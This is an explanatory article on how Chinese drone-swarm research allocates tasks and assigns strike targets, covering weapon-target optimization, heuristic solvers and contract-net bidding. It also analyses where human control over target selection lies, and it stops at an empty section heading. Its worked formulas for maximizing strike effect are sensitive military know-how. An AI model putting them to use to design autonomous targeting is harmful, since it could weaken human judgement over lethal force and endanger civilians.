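# Task allocation and target assignment algorithms in Chinese drone swarm research

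## The assignment problem and the points at which a person can decide

Task allocation is the part of planning for a drone swarm that settles which drone does which task (search, attack, damage assessment) and in what order. Target assignment is a narrower matter within it: matching drones or weapons to particular targets. Chinese universities and military institutes publish a great many algorithms for both, in journals of automation, aeronautics and systems engineering. A survey by Bi Wenhao's group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Review on UAV swarm task allocation technology*, cites about a hundred works, Chinese and foreign, and treats task allocation as a key technology for swarms on combat missions. (UAV, for unmanned aerial vehicle, is the engineers' term for a drone.)

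"Swarm" has no agreed definition. *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses a working definition of a multi-robot system whose robots coordinate their actions towards a common goal. This could cover anything from two robots to thousands. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think that direct control of each unit would be counterproductive and most likely impossible, so a person has to direct the swarm as a whole. The allocation algorithm then turns one instruction to the group into separate tasks for its members.

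Assignment algorithms are relevant to the long diplomatic argument over lethal autonomous weapons under the 1981 convention on certain conventional weapons. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) recounts a proposal that would oblige states to keep a significant human role in selecting and engaging targets. A reader can examine a published algorithm's inputs, objective and output and ask which of them a person supplies.

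### What the planner maximizes

Number the drones i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the targets j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Vᵢⱼ be the benefit to the plan if drone i takes target j. This one number can fold together how much the target matters (its target value), how likely that drone is to succeed and how far it has to fly. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan sends drone i to target j, and 0 if it does not. The problem is to choose the x's so as to

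maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ aᵢ for every drone i, and

Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every target j.

Here aᵢ is the largest number of targets drone i can take, and bⱼ is the largest number of drones that may go to target j. In the simplest version, every aᵢ and bⱼ is 1, so each drone takes at most one target and each target gets at most one drone.

The solver computes only the x's. The target list, the V's and the limits are inputs that must be set before the computation starts.

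Take three drones and three targets, with these benefits:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Drone 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Drone 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A greedy procedure takes the largest number first, so it assigns drone 1 to target 1, for 9. The largest number still open is the 6 for drone 3 at target 2, which leaves drone 2 with target 3, for 2. The total is 17. There are only six ways to give every drone its own target, so a person can check them all by hand, and one scores higher: drone 1 to target 2, drone 2 to target 1, and drone 3 to target 3, for 7 + 8 + 4 = 19. The greedy procedure misses this assignment because it never compares what the drones would lose by moving from target 1 to target 2, which is 2 points for drone 1 and 4 for drone 2.

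Much of the algorithm literature is about closing gaps like the one between 17 and 19. That gap matters little to the question of who chooses targets, because both plans cover all three targets. This changes when there are too few drones to cover every target.

Remove drone 3. The best plan for the remaining two is drone 1 to target 2 and drone 2 to target 1, for 15, and target 3 drops out. No one gave an order to spare it. Its numbers were low, and there were two drones. Now triple the value of target 3, so that its column reads 9 for drone 1 and 6 for drone 2. The best plan sends drone 1 to target 3 and drone 2 to target 1, for 17, and target 2 drops out instead. (Doubling would not have been enough: that plan would total 14, still short of 15. The switch comes when the factor passes 7/3.)

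The person who entered the factor of three has therefore chosen between target 2 and target 3, without naming a drone or giving an order about either target. Setting values is part of choosing targets whenever the plan can't cover every target, whether because there are too few drones or because of other limits. Only relative values matter, since multiplying every number in the table by ten leaves the plan unchanged.

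If a person sets the limit b₂ to 0, no plan can include target 2, however large its other numbers are. A low value only makes a target less likely to get a drone, and a change elsewhere in the table can bring it back into the plan. A designer who wants to give a commander a veto would do better to let the commander set limits than values.

### Kill probabilities, and why the problem becomes hard

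The sum above has a flaw as a model of attack. If two drones may go to the same target, the plan collects that target's benefit twice, although nobody can destroy a target twice. The weapon-target assignment problem, which operations researchers have studied since the 1950s, repairs this by counting what survives. In the version given by Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys it, Wᵢ is the number of weapons of type i in stock, and xᵢⱼ is now the number of such weapons sent to target j. The planner has to

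minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every weapon type i, with every xᵢⱼ a whole number, zero or more.

The product is the chance that target j survives every weapon sent at it, assuming the weapons succeed or fail independently. Multiplying this chance by Vⱼ gives the value the planner expects to remain.

In a hypothetical case, target A is worth 10, target B is worth 4, and each weapon has a 0.5 probability of destroying either target. The first weapon assigned to A removes 5 points of expected value and the second removes 2.5, while the first assigned to B removes 2. If two weapons are available, both therefore go to A. If B is worth 6 instead, the first weapon assigned to it removes 3 points, more than the second weapon on A, so each target gets one weapon. As in the table of three drones, the change in a target's value moves a weapon from one target to another.

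In the earlier problem, every pairing of a drone with a target had a fixed score. The number of possible plans grows too fast to try them all (ten drones and ten targets already allow 3,628,800 complete pairings), but quick exact methods have existed since the 1950s, with running times that grow only as a modest power of the number of drones. The weapon-target version is harder because what a weapon adds depends on which others go to the same target, so there is no table of fixed scores. Ahuja and colleagues credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving in 1986 that this problem is NP-complete. No known method is guaranteed to solve every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

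The difficulty comes from mixing different weapons on the same target, and two special cases avoid it. If all the weapons are identical, assigning each one in turn to the target where it removes the most expected value gives the best plan, as it did for A and B. If each target can receive at most one weapon, the formula reduces to the earlier sum with Vᵢⱼ = Vⱼpᵢⱼ, and the exact methods for that sum apply.

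NP-completeness is also a worst-case result, and authors rely on it too heavily when they use it to justify an approximate method. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own methods then solved cases of up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and found near-optimal plans for 200 of each within seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports a method that scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop, and exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours. The case for accepting an approximate plan has therefore become rather weak for the plain formula.

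The case for a better solver is stronger for the problems that swarm researchers pose. The formula above is static, meaning that the planner knows all the targets and weapons and everything happens in one stage. In the dynamic version, the planner sees the result of one stage before deciding on the next. Swarm papers add flight paths, deadlines and tasks that must be done in order. Bi and colleagues' list of open problems includes revising a plan quickly after an unexpected event, and allocating tasks across large mixed groups of vehicles when allocation and route planning depend closely on each other. A better solver would help with all of these problems, but it would not determine whether target 2 belongs on the list.

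### One computer or many

In a centralized design, one computer, on the ground or on a lead aircraft, works out the whole plan. In a distributed design, each drone computes its own part and settles conflicts by exchanging messages with other drones. "Onboard" means that the computation takes place on the drones in flight, so a plan that a lead aircraft works out for everyone is both centralized and onboard. Writers often confuse this distinction with the one between centralized and distributed designs.

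Bi and colleagues divide the algorithms into four groups, two on each side:

| Group | How it works | Traits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized, exact | Build a mathematical model of the whole problem and solve it for the best plan | Heavy load on the control centre; poor at expressing random or changing conditions | Exhaustive search, graph methods, dynamic programming, branch and bound |
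| Centralized, heuristic | Trade some quality of the plan for a shorter running time | Easy to implement and fast; results contain an element of chance; depends on a fixed control centre | Genetic algorithms, particle swarm optimization |
| Distributed, top-down | Break the task into layers of simpler sub-problems, which the drones solve by negotiation | Easy to understand and to extend; needs good communications | Market-based methods, distributed Markov decision methods, dynamic distributed constraint optimization |
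| Distributed, bottom-up | Give each drone rules for reacting to what it senses nearby, and let an allocation emerge | Simple computation; robust; insensitive to the size of the swarm | Self-organizing swarm methods, threshold response, ant colony optimization |

Branch and bound discards groups of plans once it has shown that none of them can beat the best plan found so far. Genetic algorithms combine good plans to make new ones, and particle swarm optimization moves a set of candidate plans towards the best that any of them has reached. Market-based methods have drones bid for tasks. Markov decision methods plan for outcomes that depend partly on chance. Constraint optimization looks for choices that respect the limits linking one drone to another. Under threshold response, a drone takes up a task once the need for it passes a set level.

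"Top-down" here means that a large problem is broken into smaller ones, which does not require a commander at the top. An earlier Chinese survey, *Research review of UAV swarm mission planning method* (Jia and Wang, 2021), used "top-down" and "bottom-up" to divide the whole field into planning by logic and rules and planning by the swarm's emergent behaviour. Bi and colleagues use the terms only for distributed methods.

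A method's name does not show where it runs. Ant colony optimization is listed among the distributed methods in the table, but a single computer on the ground can run it. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), by the Australian group of Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, mentions it alongside genetic algorithms in describing a weapon-target literature that centralized methods have dominated.

Some assignment methods fall between centralized and fully distributed. *Multi-UAV Task Assignment for Grouped Tasks Based on Distribution Auction Algorithm* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2018) begins with an auction in which each drone pursues its own best result but all of them use a shared storage centre. It then removes the centre and has the drones reach the same data by consensus, through repeated exchanges between neighbours. Only the second version is fully distributed. Both versions maximize the total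 benefit over the same kind of problem, and removing the centre does not change who decides what a task is worth.

Verbruggen sorts swarms by command structure rather than mathematics: a single leader, a hierarchy, coordination by consensus, or coordination that emerges as each unit responds to its neighbours. Her account of the trade-offs partly agrees with the Chinese table. Centralized swarms find good-enough solutions quickly and their behaviour is easier to plan in advance, but losing the leader does them serious harm. Decentralized swarms have no single point of failure, but each unit acts on local information and the swarm's overall behaviour is harder to predict.

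Bi and colleagues say that top-down distributed methods need good communications, while Verbruggen says that decentralized swarms can manage with little bandwidth. The two claims are compatible because they refer to different links. Drones that negotiate have to exchange many messages with one another, but they can do without a constant link to the operator. A person would use that operator link to approve or stop an assignment.

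### Six questions

Six questions locate the human role in a design of any of these kinds.

1. Who supplies the target list?
2. Who sets the target values?
3. Where does the computation of the assignment run?
4. Is there an approval step, a point at which a person must accept an assignment before the drones carry it out?
5. Who decides what happens when a new target appears or a drone is lost?
6. How did the authors test the design?

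It is often hard to tell whether a person chooses the targets. Many formulations begin with a given set of targets, which shows only that the assignment algorithm does not build the list. The list might come from an officer, from recognition software on the drones, or from the authors, who needed targets for a simulation.

Saying that "a person" sets the target values can also mislead, because that person may be the commander of a mission or an engineer who fixed a weight years before. Verbruggen contrasts two existing weapon systems in this respect. Before a mission with the American naval system Aegis, commanders write a specific doctrine that limits what the system may do. Operators of the Patriot air defence system choose among modes that its makers programmed in advance. She reports an argument that Aegis is meant to capture the commander's intent, while Patriot embodies that of its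 designers and testers. Both kinds of swarm algorithm contain human input, but one with adjustable target values can be like Aegis, while one with a built-in formula for value is closer to Patriot.

Where a plan is computed matters mostly because it affects whether a person can review it. If a ground station computes the plan before take-off, someone can spend an hour reading it. That kind of review is not possible when twenty drones recompute the plan among themselves in flight, unless the designers add a pause and a working communications link.

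Approval is the most visible of the human roles, but it is easy to overrate. Verbruggen warns that operators who make the executive decision to strike may still not be meaningfully engaged, because they may have lost track of the situation or may accept a machine's recommendation without examining it. The three-drone example shows a further weakness. An operator who sees the plan worth 15 can accept or refuse its two pairings, but does not see target 3 or the value that excluded it from the plan.

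The fifth question distinguishes pre-allocation, the plan made before the mission, from reallocation, the revision of that plan during the mission. A design can give a person full control of pre-allocation and none of reallocation. Jiang, Ma and Xue (2025), in *Autonomous Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms*, treat the two as separate problems. They construct a distributed method for pre-allocation when every drone works, then a second algorithm that revises part of that plan after a drone develops a fault. The removal of drone 3 in the example also required reallocation. If the drones had re-solved the problem on their own, they would have abandoned target 3 in mid-flight because of numbers that someone entered beforehand, perhaps without considering what would happen if a drone went missing.

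Xu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both tested their methods in simulation. A simulation can show that an algorithm finds good plans for the cases researchers invented, but it provides little evidence about radio links under jamming and less about an operator under stress. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that the few outdoor demonstrations of swarms had assumed good communications and had either simplified the surroundings or shrunk the swarm. That judgement is now several years old, and determining whether it still holds for a particular system requires evidence about that system.

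### How "human input" and "onboard optimization" can both be true

People who disagree about whether a swarm chooses its own targets are sometimes describing the same design. UNIDIR's brief distinguishes between the command a person gives, the control architecture that distributes tasks among the robots, and the coordination by which the robots carry out the tasks. Under ensemble-level control, one of the architectures it describes, a person broadcasts a command to the whole group and the individual robots then decide how to execute it. Such a design therefore involves both human input and onboard computation, at different stages.

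The algorithm of Mammadov and colleagues is a clear mathematical example, whether or not the work is Chinese. Every agent in the network, such as a drone, receives the same identifying number and value for each target, but knows the costs and kill probabilities of only its own weapons. The agents bid according to how much expected target value a weapon would remove, settle conflicts by consensus and arrive at a complete matching without a central command node. The formulation takes the answers to the first two questions as inputs, without specifying whether a person or another program provides them. The agents settle the third question by computing the assignment themselves.

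If an officer supplied the numbers, a human selected the targets in the sense of deciding what was on the list and how much each entry mattered. The swarm also selected them, in that it determined which weapon went to which target and, if weapons ran short, which targets got none.

The phrases "human input" and "onboard optimization" are both broad. One weight entered before take-off counts as human input, and working out a flight order for three targets that an officer has already approved one by one counts as onboard optimization. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully describe two very different systems as combining both. In the first, an officer lists the targets, sets their values and releases the swarm, which handles every later change by itself. This officer answers questions one and two but has no say after launch. In the second, the drones find and value the targets on their own,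 and the officer's only role is to press a key to accept a finished plan.

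## Central planning by heuristic optimization

A heuristic optimizer looks for a good plan by trial and improvement. It writes a complete plan as a string of numbers, scores it, varies the string, keeps the better versions and repeats. It stops after a set number of rounds, or when the score no longer improves, and returns a plan without proving that it is the best one. In most designs a single computer runs the whole search, using data on every drone and every target.

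For the three drones and three targets of the earlier example, a string of three digits is enough. The position in the string stands for the drone and the digit for its target, so 132 sends drone 1 to target 1, drone 2 to target 3 and drone 3 to target 2. The score is the sum of the three benefits:

| String | 123 | 132 | 213 | 231 | 312 | 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 17 | 17 | 19 | 14 | 17 | 12 |

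If the program starts from the greedy plan, 132, and swaps two digits at a time, it can reach 312, 231 or 123, none of which scores more than 17. A program that accepts only improvements stops here, at a local optimum, and never finds 213. If it also accepts ties, it can move to 123, and one more swap gives 213. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse plan too, with probability e^(−d/T), where d is the loss in score and T is a "temperature" that the program lowers step by step. It accepts almost any swap early on and little but improvements later.

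The string can represent only a fixed set of targets, so if its digits run from 1 to 3, variation cannot produce a plan for a fourth. The algorithm uses target values when it scores a plan but not in the swapping step.

Sources disagree about how well these methods escape local optima. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a review, says that genetic algorithms, particle swarm optimization and simulated annealing find workable plans without easily getting stuck. *Multi-UAV Reconnaissance Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Targets* (Chen, Nan and Yang, 2019) says that traditional methods of this family easily settle on a solution too early as drones and targets multiply. Both claims are too general to test, but the concern about settling too early helps to explain why new variants keep appearing. Researchers also have a theoretical reason to tailor a method to the problem at hand, since David Wolpert and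 William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems.

### Ants, wolves and particles

The methods differ mainly in how they vary the strings.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings, picks pairs with a preference for high scores, and joins part of one string to part of the other, a step called crossover. It also makes occasional random changes, called mutations. When the goal is to minimize a cost, the score can be 1 divided by that cost, as in *Toward Autonomous UAV Swarm Navigation*, a review of route planning. Crossover can produce invalid assignments. For example, joining the first digit of 123 to the last two of 312 gives 112, which sends two drones to target 1 and none to target 3. Designers have to repair such strings or prevent them. *Cooperative Combat Task Assignment Optimization Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles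 Cluster* restricts crossover and mutation to tasks of the same kind, which keeps a search task out of a slot meant for an attack.

In particle swarm optimization each candidate plan is a "particle" with a position x and a velocity v. In every round the program computes

v ← wv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x), then x ← x + v,

where p is the best position that particle has had, g is the best that any particle has had, w, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. This works well for quantities such as lengths. Target numbers are only labels, though, and target 2 is not halfway between targets 1 and 3 in any useful sense, so assignment versions need a different way of moving. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Knee Point Based Coevolution Multi-objective Particle Swarm Optimization Algorithm*, base theirs on crossover, which is a genetic operation. The families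 overlap more than their names suggest.

Ant colony optimization builds each string from scratch, one digit at a time. The chance that drone i gets target j is proportional to τᵢⱼ^α ηᵢⱼ^β, where η is a fixed rule-of-thumb score, such as nearness, τ is called pheromone, and the exponents α and β set their relative weight. After scoring a batch of plans, the program lowers every τ a little and raises those for the pairings in the best plans. If 213 is among the best plans, with a score of 19, later batches are more likely to send drone 1 to target 2.

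A wolf pack algorithm treats the best string so far as the lead wolf. The program makes small trial changes to some of the other strings and copies entries from the leader into the rest. It then searches closely around the leader and replaces the worst strings with new ones. A bee colony algorithm varies every string a little, gives extra trials to those that score well, and discards any that has failed to improve after a set number of attempts. Researchers are still introducing algorithms based on other animals. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UAV task allocation method based on hybrid bald eagle-aquila optimization*, combine the search rules of two eagle-inspired methods and report better overall performance than five other algorithms.

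The particles, ants and wolves in these algorithms are candidate plans in a computer's memory, so the word "swarm" in their names does not mean that the drones decide collectively. A hundred particles can plan for three drones, and the same method can schedule a factory. Bi and colleagues list ant colony optimization as distributed, but it can run either on a central computer or across the drones, with each drone improving its own route and exchanging plans with the others.

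Ant colony optimization appeared early in this literature. In 2008, Su Fei, Chen Yan and Shen Lincheng published a method for cooperative multi-task assignment that divided labour among several ant colonies. It appeared in a supplement of *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*. The next article in the supplement, *Multi-UCAVs task assignment simulation platform based on parallel ant colony optimization* (2008), came from Beihang University in Beijing and dealt with target assignment for unmanned combat aircraft. It included a graphical interface, built in MATLAB, for users of the simulation platform.

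### What goes into the score

Most planners optimize for more than one objective. Suppose plan A takes 100 km of flying and 60 minutes, and plan B takes 130 km and 40 minutes. If the program minimizes a × distance + b × time, it chooses plan B when b is more than 1.5 times a. The objective weights a and b thus determine how many extra kilometres of flying are acceptable to save a minute.

Weights can also determine which targets are assigned a drone. In the earlier two-target example, the first weapon sent to target B removed 2 points of expected value. If each weapon used carries a penalty of c points, sending that weapon is worthwhile when c is 1.5 but not when c is 2.5, even though target B's value is unchanged. A person who approves the target values without seeing the weights has therefore approved only part of the choice. In some designs, an operator enters these preferences explicitly.

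Chen and colleagues, at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, build priorities into the formula that scores plans for drones that only do reconnaissance. Each task has an importance weight, which the model takes as given, and the weights add up to 1. If a plan leaves out any task, its score is the number of drones available plus 2, minus the total weight of the tasks it covers. If it covers every task, its score is the number of drones it uses. Lower scores are better, so a complete plan always scores better than an incomplete one, and if some tasks must be left out, the program drops the least important combination it can. With eight drones, for example, a plan that omits a task weighted 0.1 scores 9.1, one that omits a task weighted 0.3 scores 9.3, and any complete plan scores 8 or less.

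Their encoding also makes it easy to see which tasks a plan omits. One row of the string lists the tasks and another lists the drones, with a 0 where no drone was available. By contrast, the two-drone plan worth 15 in the earlier example did not list target 3 at all.

Another way to handle several aims is multi-objective optimization, which does not fix the weights in advance. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on one. Plans A and B above do not dominate each other, so the optimizer keeps both. It returns the whole set of undominated plans. Wang and colleagues at Wuhan University, the National University of Defense Technology and Tsinghua University apply this method to two aims, total flight distance and completion time. The "knee points" in their title are plans at which a small gain on one aim would require a large loss on the other, and the algorithm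 uses them to guide the search.

Their largest test has 24 targets, 11 reconnaissance drones and 9 combat drones. Each target must be observed, struck and assessed for damage. The input table lists each target's location and the requirements for each task, but has no column for target value. Whoever fills in such a table makes the main decision about targets by choosing which ones to include.

Wang and colleagues compare their method with four other optimizers by hypervolume, which measures the quality and variety of the set of plans returned. Their method has the highest average in all four test cases, leading the runner-up by about 1 per cent with 6 targets and about 4 per cent with 24. In the largest case, this lead is smaller than the standard deviation of the method's own results across runs. The difference matters to optimizer designers but would hardly change a commander's view of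 the plan.

One plan still has to be chosen from the set, and this is a natural point for a person to decide. *UAVS Cooperative Task Allocation Based on Multiobjective MSQPSO Algorithm* (Han, Yao and Sun, 2017), from the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, ends with a multi-objective decision step that selects the allocation. It is unclear from the abstract whether an officer makes this selection or a formula determines it.

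*Centralized Cooperative Task Preallocation for Heterogeneous UAVs* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the most openly military objective among these works. It addresses pre-allocation for a mixed group of drones in intense urban combat, where one drone may take several targets or several drones may strike one. The planner maximizes a "total strike benefit" that accounts for damage to the targets, time and ammunition. It searches with a bee colony algorithm that adds genetic operations and starts from plans built by a partly random greedy procedure. The paper reports better plans and faster computation in simulation than conventional algorithms.

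Combining damage, time and ammunition into a single benefit figure requires a decision about how much each counts relative to the others. Xia and colleagues do not say in their abstract who makes that decision, or who supplies the targets and their values. They also do not name risk to civilians as a factor, which is a striking gap for a method meant for cities, though their list is open-ended and the full model may include more.

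### Measuring the optimizer against a faster planner

In *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) present a distributed planner meant to avoid the time that central search takes. All five work at Zhejiang University's School of Aeronautics and Astronautics in Hangzhou. They use simulated annealing as the benchmark, so the article measures the benefits and drawbacks of a heuristic optimizer.

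The model has identical fixed-wing drones and a larger number of stationary targets at known locations. Each target must be visited exactly once, every drone starts from the base and returns to it, and some targets require a particular direction of approach. The aim is to minimize the total length of the drones' Dubins paths, which join arcs and straight lines into a route that an aircraft with a minimum turning radius can fly. The tasks are flying over a point, following a line, circling or sweeping an area. The model leaves out obstacles, danger zones and fuel limits.

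Before the drones start, a clustering step groups the targets by location and gives each drone one group. Whenever a drone finishes a task, it chooses the next by a greedy rule based on Dubins distance. (A variant uses the Hungarian algorithm, one of the exact methods for the simple assignment problem.) The main comparison covers 50 random layouts of 25 targets for four drones:

| Method | Average total distance | Average total planning time |
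|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 21,236 m | 80.4 s |
| Clustering, then greedy by Dubins distance | 23,268 m | 0.008 s |
| Hungarian, straight-line distance | 25,491 m | 5.7 s |
| Auction, straight-line distance | 25,675 m | 5.9 s |
| Greedy, straight-line distance | 27,070 m | 5.8 s |
| Greedy by Dubins distance, no clustering | 27,283 m | 0.026 s |

Liu and colleagues accept paths that are 9.57 per cent longer in exchange for a plan that takes about a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. The shorter routes come from the clustering. Without it, the greedy rule does slightly worse with Dubins distances than with straight-line distances.

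Both headline figures need some caution. Liu and colleagues call the simulated annealing result optimal, but simulated annealing does not guarantee an optimum, so the true gap may be larger than 9.57 per cent. Oddly, the greedy method took over 200 times longer with straight-line distances than with Dubins distances, although their own measurements show that a straight-line distance is quicker to compute. The cause is probably how they coded the baselines, perhaps the extra step that smooths straight routes into flyable ones. A more carefully coded optimizer might well need less than 80 seconds.

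When a new target appears, the software assigns it to the drone whose cluster centre is nearest. When a drone fails, its unfinished tasks pass to other drones by the same rule. In one test a drone failed after 50 seconds and another took over its two remaining tasks. Liu and colleagues want the swarm itself to sense new tasks after launch and add them to the target list.

### The six questions

| Question | Wang and colleagues | Xia and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
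|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the target list? | The authors, as an input table | Not stated in the abstract | A random generator in the tests; the drones add new targets |
| Who sets the target values? | No value in the input table | Not stated in the abstract | Nobody; only path length counts |
| Where does the computation run? | In one program that encodes the whole plan | Centrally | On the drones by design; on one PC in the tests |
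| Is there an approval step? | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | None |
| Who decides after a change? | The test data are fixed | The method covers only the plan made beforehand | The software, by distance |
| How did the authors test it? | Simulation, four cases | Simulation | Simulation |

The answers on human approval are based only on what the papers describe, and an architecture may permit more. Xia and colleagues' planner finishes before the mission, which leaves time for an officer to review the plan and send it back, but their abstract doesn't mention such a review. A heuristic search that takes eighty seconds is too slow for a drone waiting for its next task, but the delay doesn't matter when the plan is made the evening before.

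Liu and colleagues' method gives an officer less to review at take-off. The targets have been divided among the drones by then, but there are no routes or order of visits, because each drone chooses its next task only when it has finished the last. The officer could check the division but would have no part in the drones' later choices.

Review is part of a design only if the design specifies who sees the plan, whether the omitted targets and the weights appear with it, and what happens if the plan is rejected. The last point matters because these programs use random numbers, so an officer who rejects a plan and runs the search again may get a different plan from the same inputs.

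## Contract-net designs in which drones tender and bid for tasks

In a contract net, one agent announces a task, others bid, and the announcer awards the task to the most suitable bidder, so no central optimizer is needed. *A Two-Stage Distributed Task Assignment Algorithm Based on Contract Net Protocol* (Wang, Lv and Yan, 2023) lists the contract net and the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) among the most widely used distributed methods for reassigning tasks during a mission.

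The announcer has most of the power because it determines that a task exists, when to offer it and who gets it. It therefore matters a good deal whether a person can be the announcer.

### Announce, bid, award, confirm

Reid Smith introduced the idea in *The Contract Net* (1977). By the time he published the specification, *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), he was at a Canadian defence research establishment. His subject was a network of computers that share no memory, none of which knows enough to solve the whole problem. Some have tasks to hand out and others are idle, and the protocol lets them find each other:

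1. **Announce.** A computer with a task becomes the task's "manager". It sends out a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Computers that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and gives the task to the best bidder. It can do so before the deadline if a good enough bid arrives.
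4. **Confirm.** The winner takes on the task. Smith's basic exchange ends with the award, but Zhang, Liu and Wu (2022), in *A Dynamic Task Scheduling Method for Multiple UAVs*, add a signing stage in which the two sides conclude the contract and update their plans.

Any computer can act as "manager" or "contractor", and a contractor can split its task, announce the parts and become their manager. The protocol does not use the rising prices of an auction algorithm, and a task usually needs only one round of bids. The protocol also does not require a machine to send the announcement, and some later Chinese designs give that role to a manned aircraft.

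Smith thought that a single priority number was generally not enough for ranking tasks. Ranking tasks this way requires every computer to agree on what is important, and importance to fit on one scale. Most of the drone designs depend on these conditions because they give each task a single value.

When an announcer offers tasks one at a time, their order also affects the allocation. In the earlier example of three drones and three targets, each drone bids its benefit and can accept one target. If the announcer offers target 1 before target 2, drone 1 wins target 1 and the total benefit is 17. If it offers target 2 first, the drones reach the best plan, with a total of 19. With only drones 1 and 2 available, the last target announced gets no drone, however high its value, so the order alone can determine which targets are assigned.

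### Qin and colleagues' swarm in groups

*Distributed Grouping Cooperative Dynamic Task Assignment Method of UAV Swarm* (2022) applies the contract-net protocol to drones that have to reconnoitre each target and then attack it. Qin Boyu, Zhang Dong and their two co-authors work at the School of Astronautics of Northwestern Polytechnical University. The paper also appears in *Intelligent Autonomous Decision-Making and Cooperative Control Technology of High-Speed Vehicle Swarms* (2022), a special issue that Zhang edited with Huang Wei of the National University of Defense Technology.

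The swarm has one top leader, several group leaders and a larger number of followers, all of them drones. Followers communicate only within their own group. Before the mission, the top leader announces each known target to the group leaders. Each group leader then runs a second contract net inside its group, offering the reconnaissance and attack tasks to its followers and sometimes bidding as well. The group leader adds up the best bids and submits the total to the top leader as the group's bid. The top leader awards the target to the group with the highest total.

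An individual drone's bid is

B = h·R·d − F·L/h

where R is the maximum value of the task and h is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well the drone would survive the route. F is its fuel use per metre and L is the distance. The factor d is 1 if the drone can start as soon as the task's time window opens, and falls towards 0 as the start gets later.

Suppose a task is worth 100, the fuel term F·L is 20 and the drone would arrive on time. On a safe route, with h = 1, the drone bids 80. On a more dangerous route, with h = 0.4, its bid would be 40 − 50 = −10, so it stays out of the bidding. Doubling the task's value raises the bid on that route to 30, and the drone may then take the task. The value R therefore affects how much danger a drone will accept as well as which task it prefers. The formula has no term for people or objects near the target.

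In the simulations, Qin and colleagues set R at 100 for every reconnaissance task and 150 for every attack, so all targets count equally, including those the swarm discovers in flight.

#### What triggers a new tender

A new round of bidding starts when an unknown target is detected or when damage or a fault lowers a drone's survivability below a set minimum.

A drone that finds a target reports it to its group leader, which announces it to the other group leaders. The announcement includes a threshold for each task, equal to what the leader's own group could achieve, and other drones bid only if they can beat it. If two groups find the same target, the negotiation with the higher threshold continues and the other stops. When a drone fails, its group leader first offers the unfinished tasks within the group, and offers them to other groups only if no drone in its own can take them.

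Only group leaders can bid on these later tenders, and no step in the published procedure refers the result to the top leader. Even if an officer had approved the initial plan through the top leader, the procedure would not send a revision back to that officer.

In the article, the announcing drone "authorizes" the winning group, which then formally authorizes its members. Both authorizations follow automatically from comparing bids, although the term suggests an approval step.

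#### What the simulations found

The main simulation has eleven drones in two groups and six known targets. Each target requires a reconnaissance task and an attack task, and the method assigned all twelve tasks to nine of the drones. Qin and colleagues then tested two kinds of disruption separately.

| Event | Reallocation |
|---|---|
| Drone 5 finds target 8 at 109.1 s | Drone 4 reconnoitres; drone 6 attacks from 175.8 s |
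| Drone 8 finds target 7 at 237.9 s | Drone 8 reconnoitres; drone 3 attacks from 291.0 s |
| Drone 5 fails at 97.5 s, with two reconnaissance tasks left | Drone 4, from the same group, takes one; drone 8, from the other group, takes the other |

All tasks were still covered after the failure, but the replacement drones were less suitable. Their winning bids for drone 5's two tasks totalled about 84, compared with about 121 for drone 5's own bids.

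The planned attacks on the newly found targets start 67 and 53 seconds after discovery. The algorithm takes little of that time, since a run with 50 drones and 10 targets took 1.66 seconds. A person could use much of the rest to look at the target, but the model includes no such check. Anyone who wanted to see the reconnaissance first would have little time, because it begins only 20 seconds before the attack.

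In the model, a drone "discovers and confirms" a target as soon as the target lies within its sensor's coverage. The simulated drones therefore cannot mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and the results do not show how often a real swarm would announce the wrong object.

Qin and colleagues also timed their method against the ant colony algorithm that Su, Chen and Shen published in 2008:

| Drones | Targets | Contract net | Ant colony, 50 rounds |
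|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1.66 s | 41.5 s |
| 250 | 10 | 1.98 s | 112.5 s |
| 150 | 25 | 5.30 s | 179.0 s |

Adding targets slows the contract net more than adding drones does. Qin and colleagues compare the methods only on time. They treat any feasible plan as a solution and do not report which method found better plans, so it is unknown whether the faster method sacrifices plan quality. They ran everything on one personal computer, so the times also exclude the delays of a real radio network. Zhang Dong's group later studied the case in which communication fails.

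### Amending a plan made before flight

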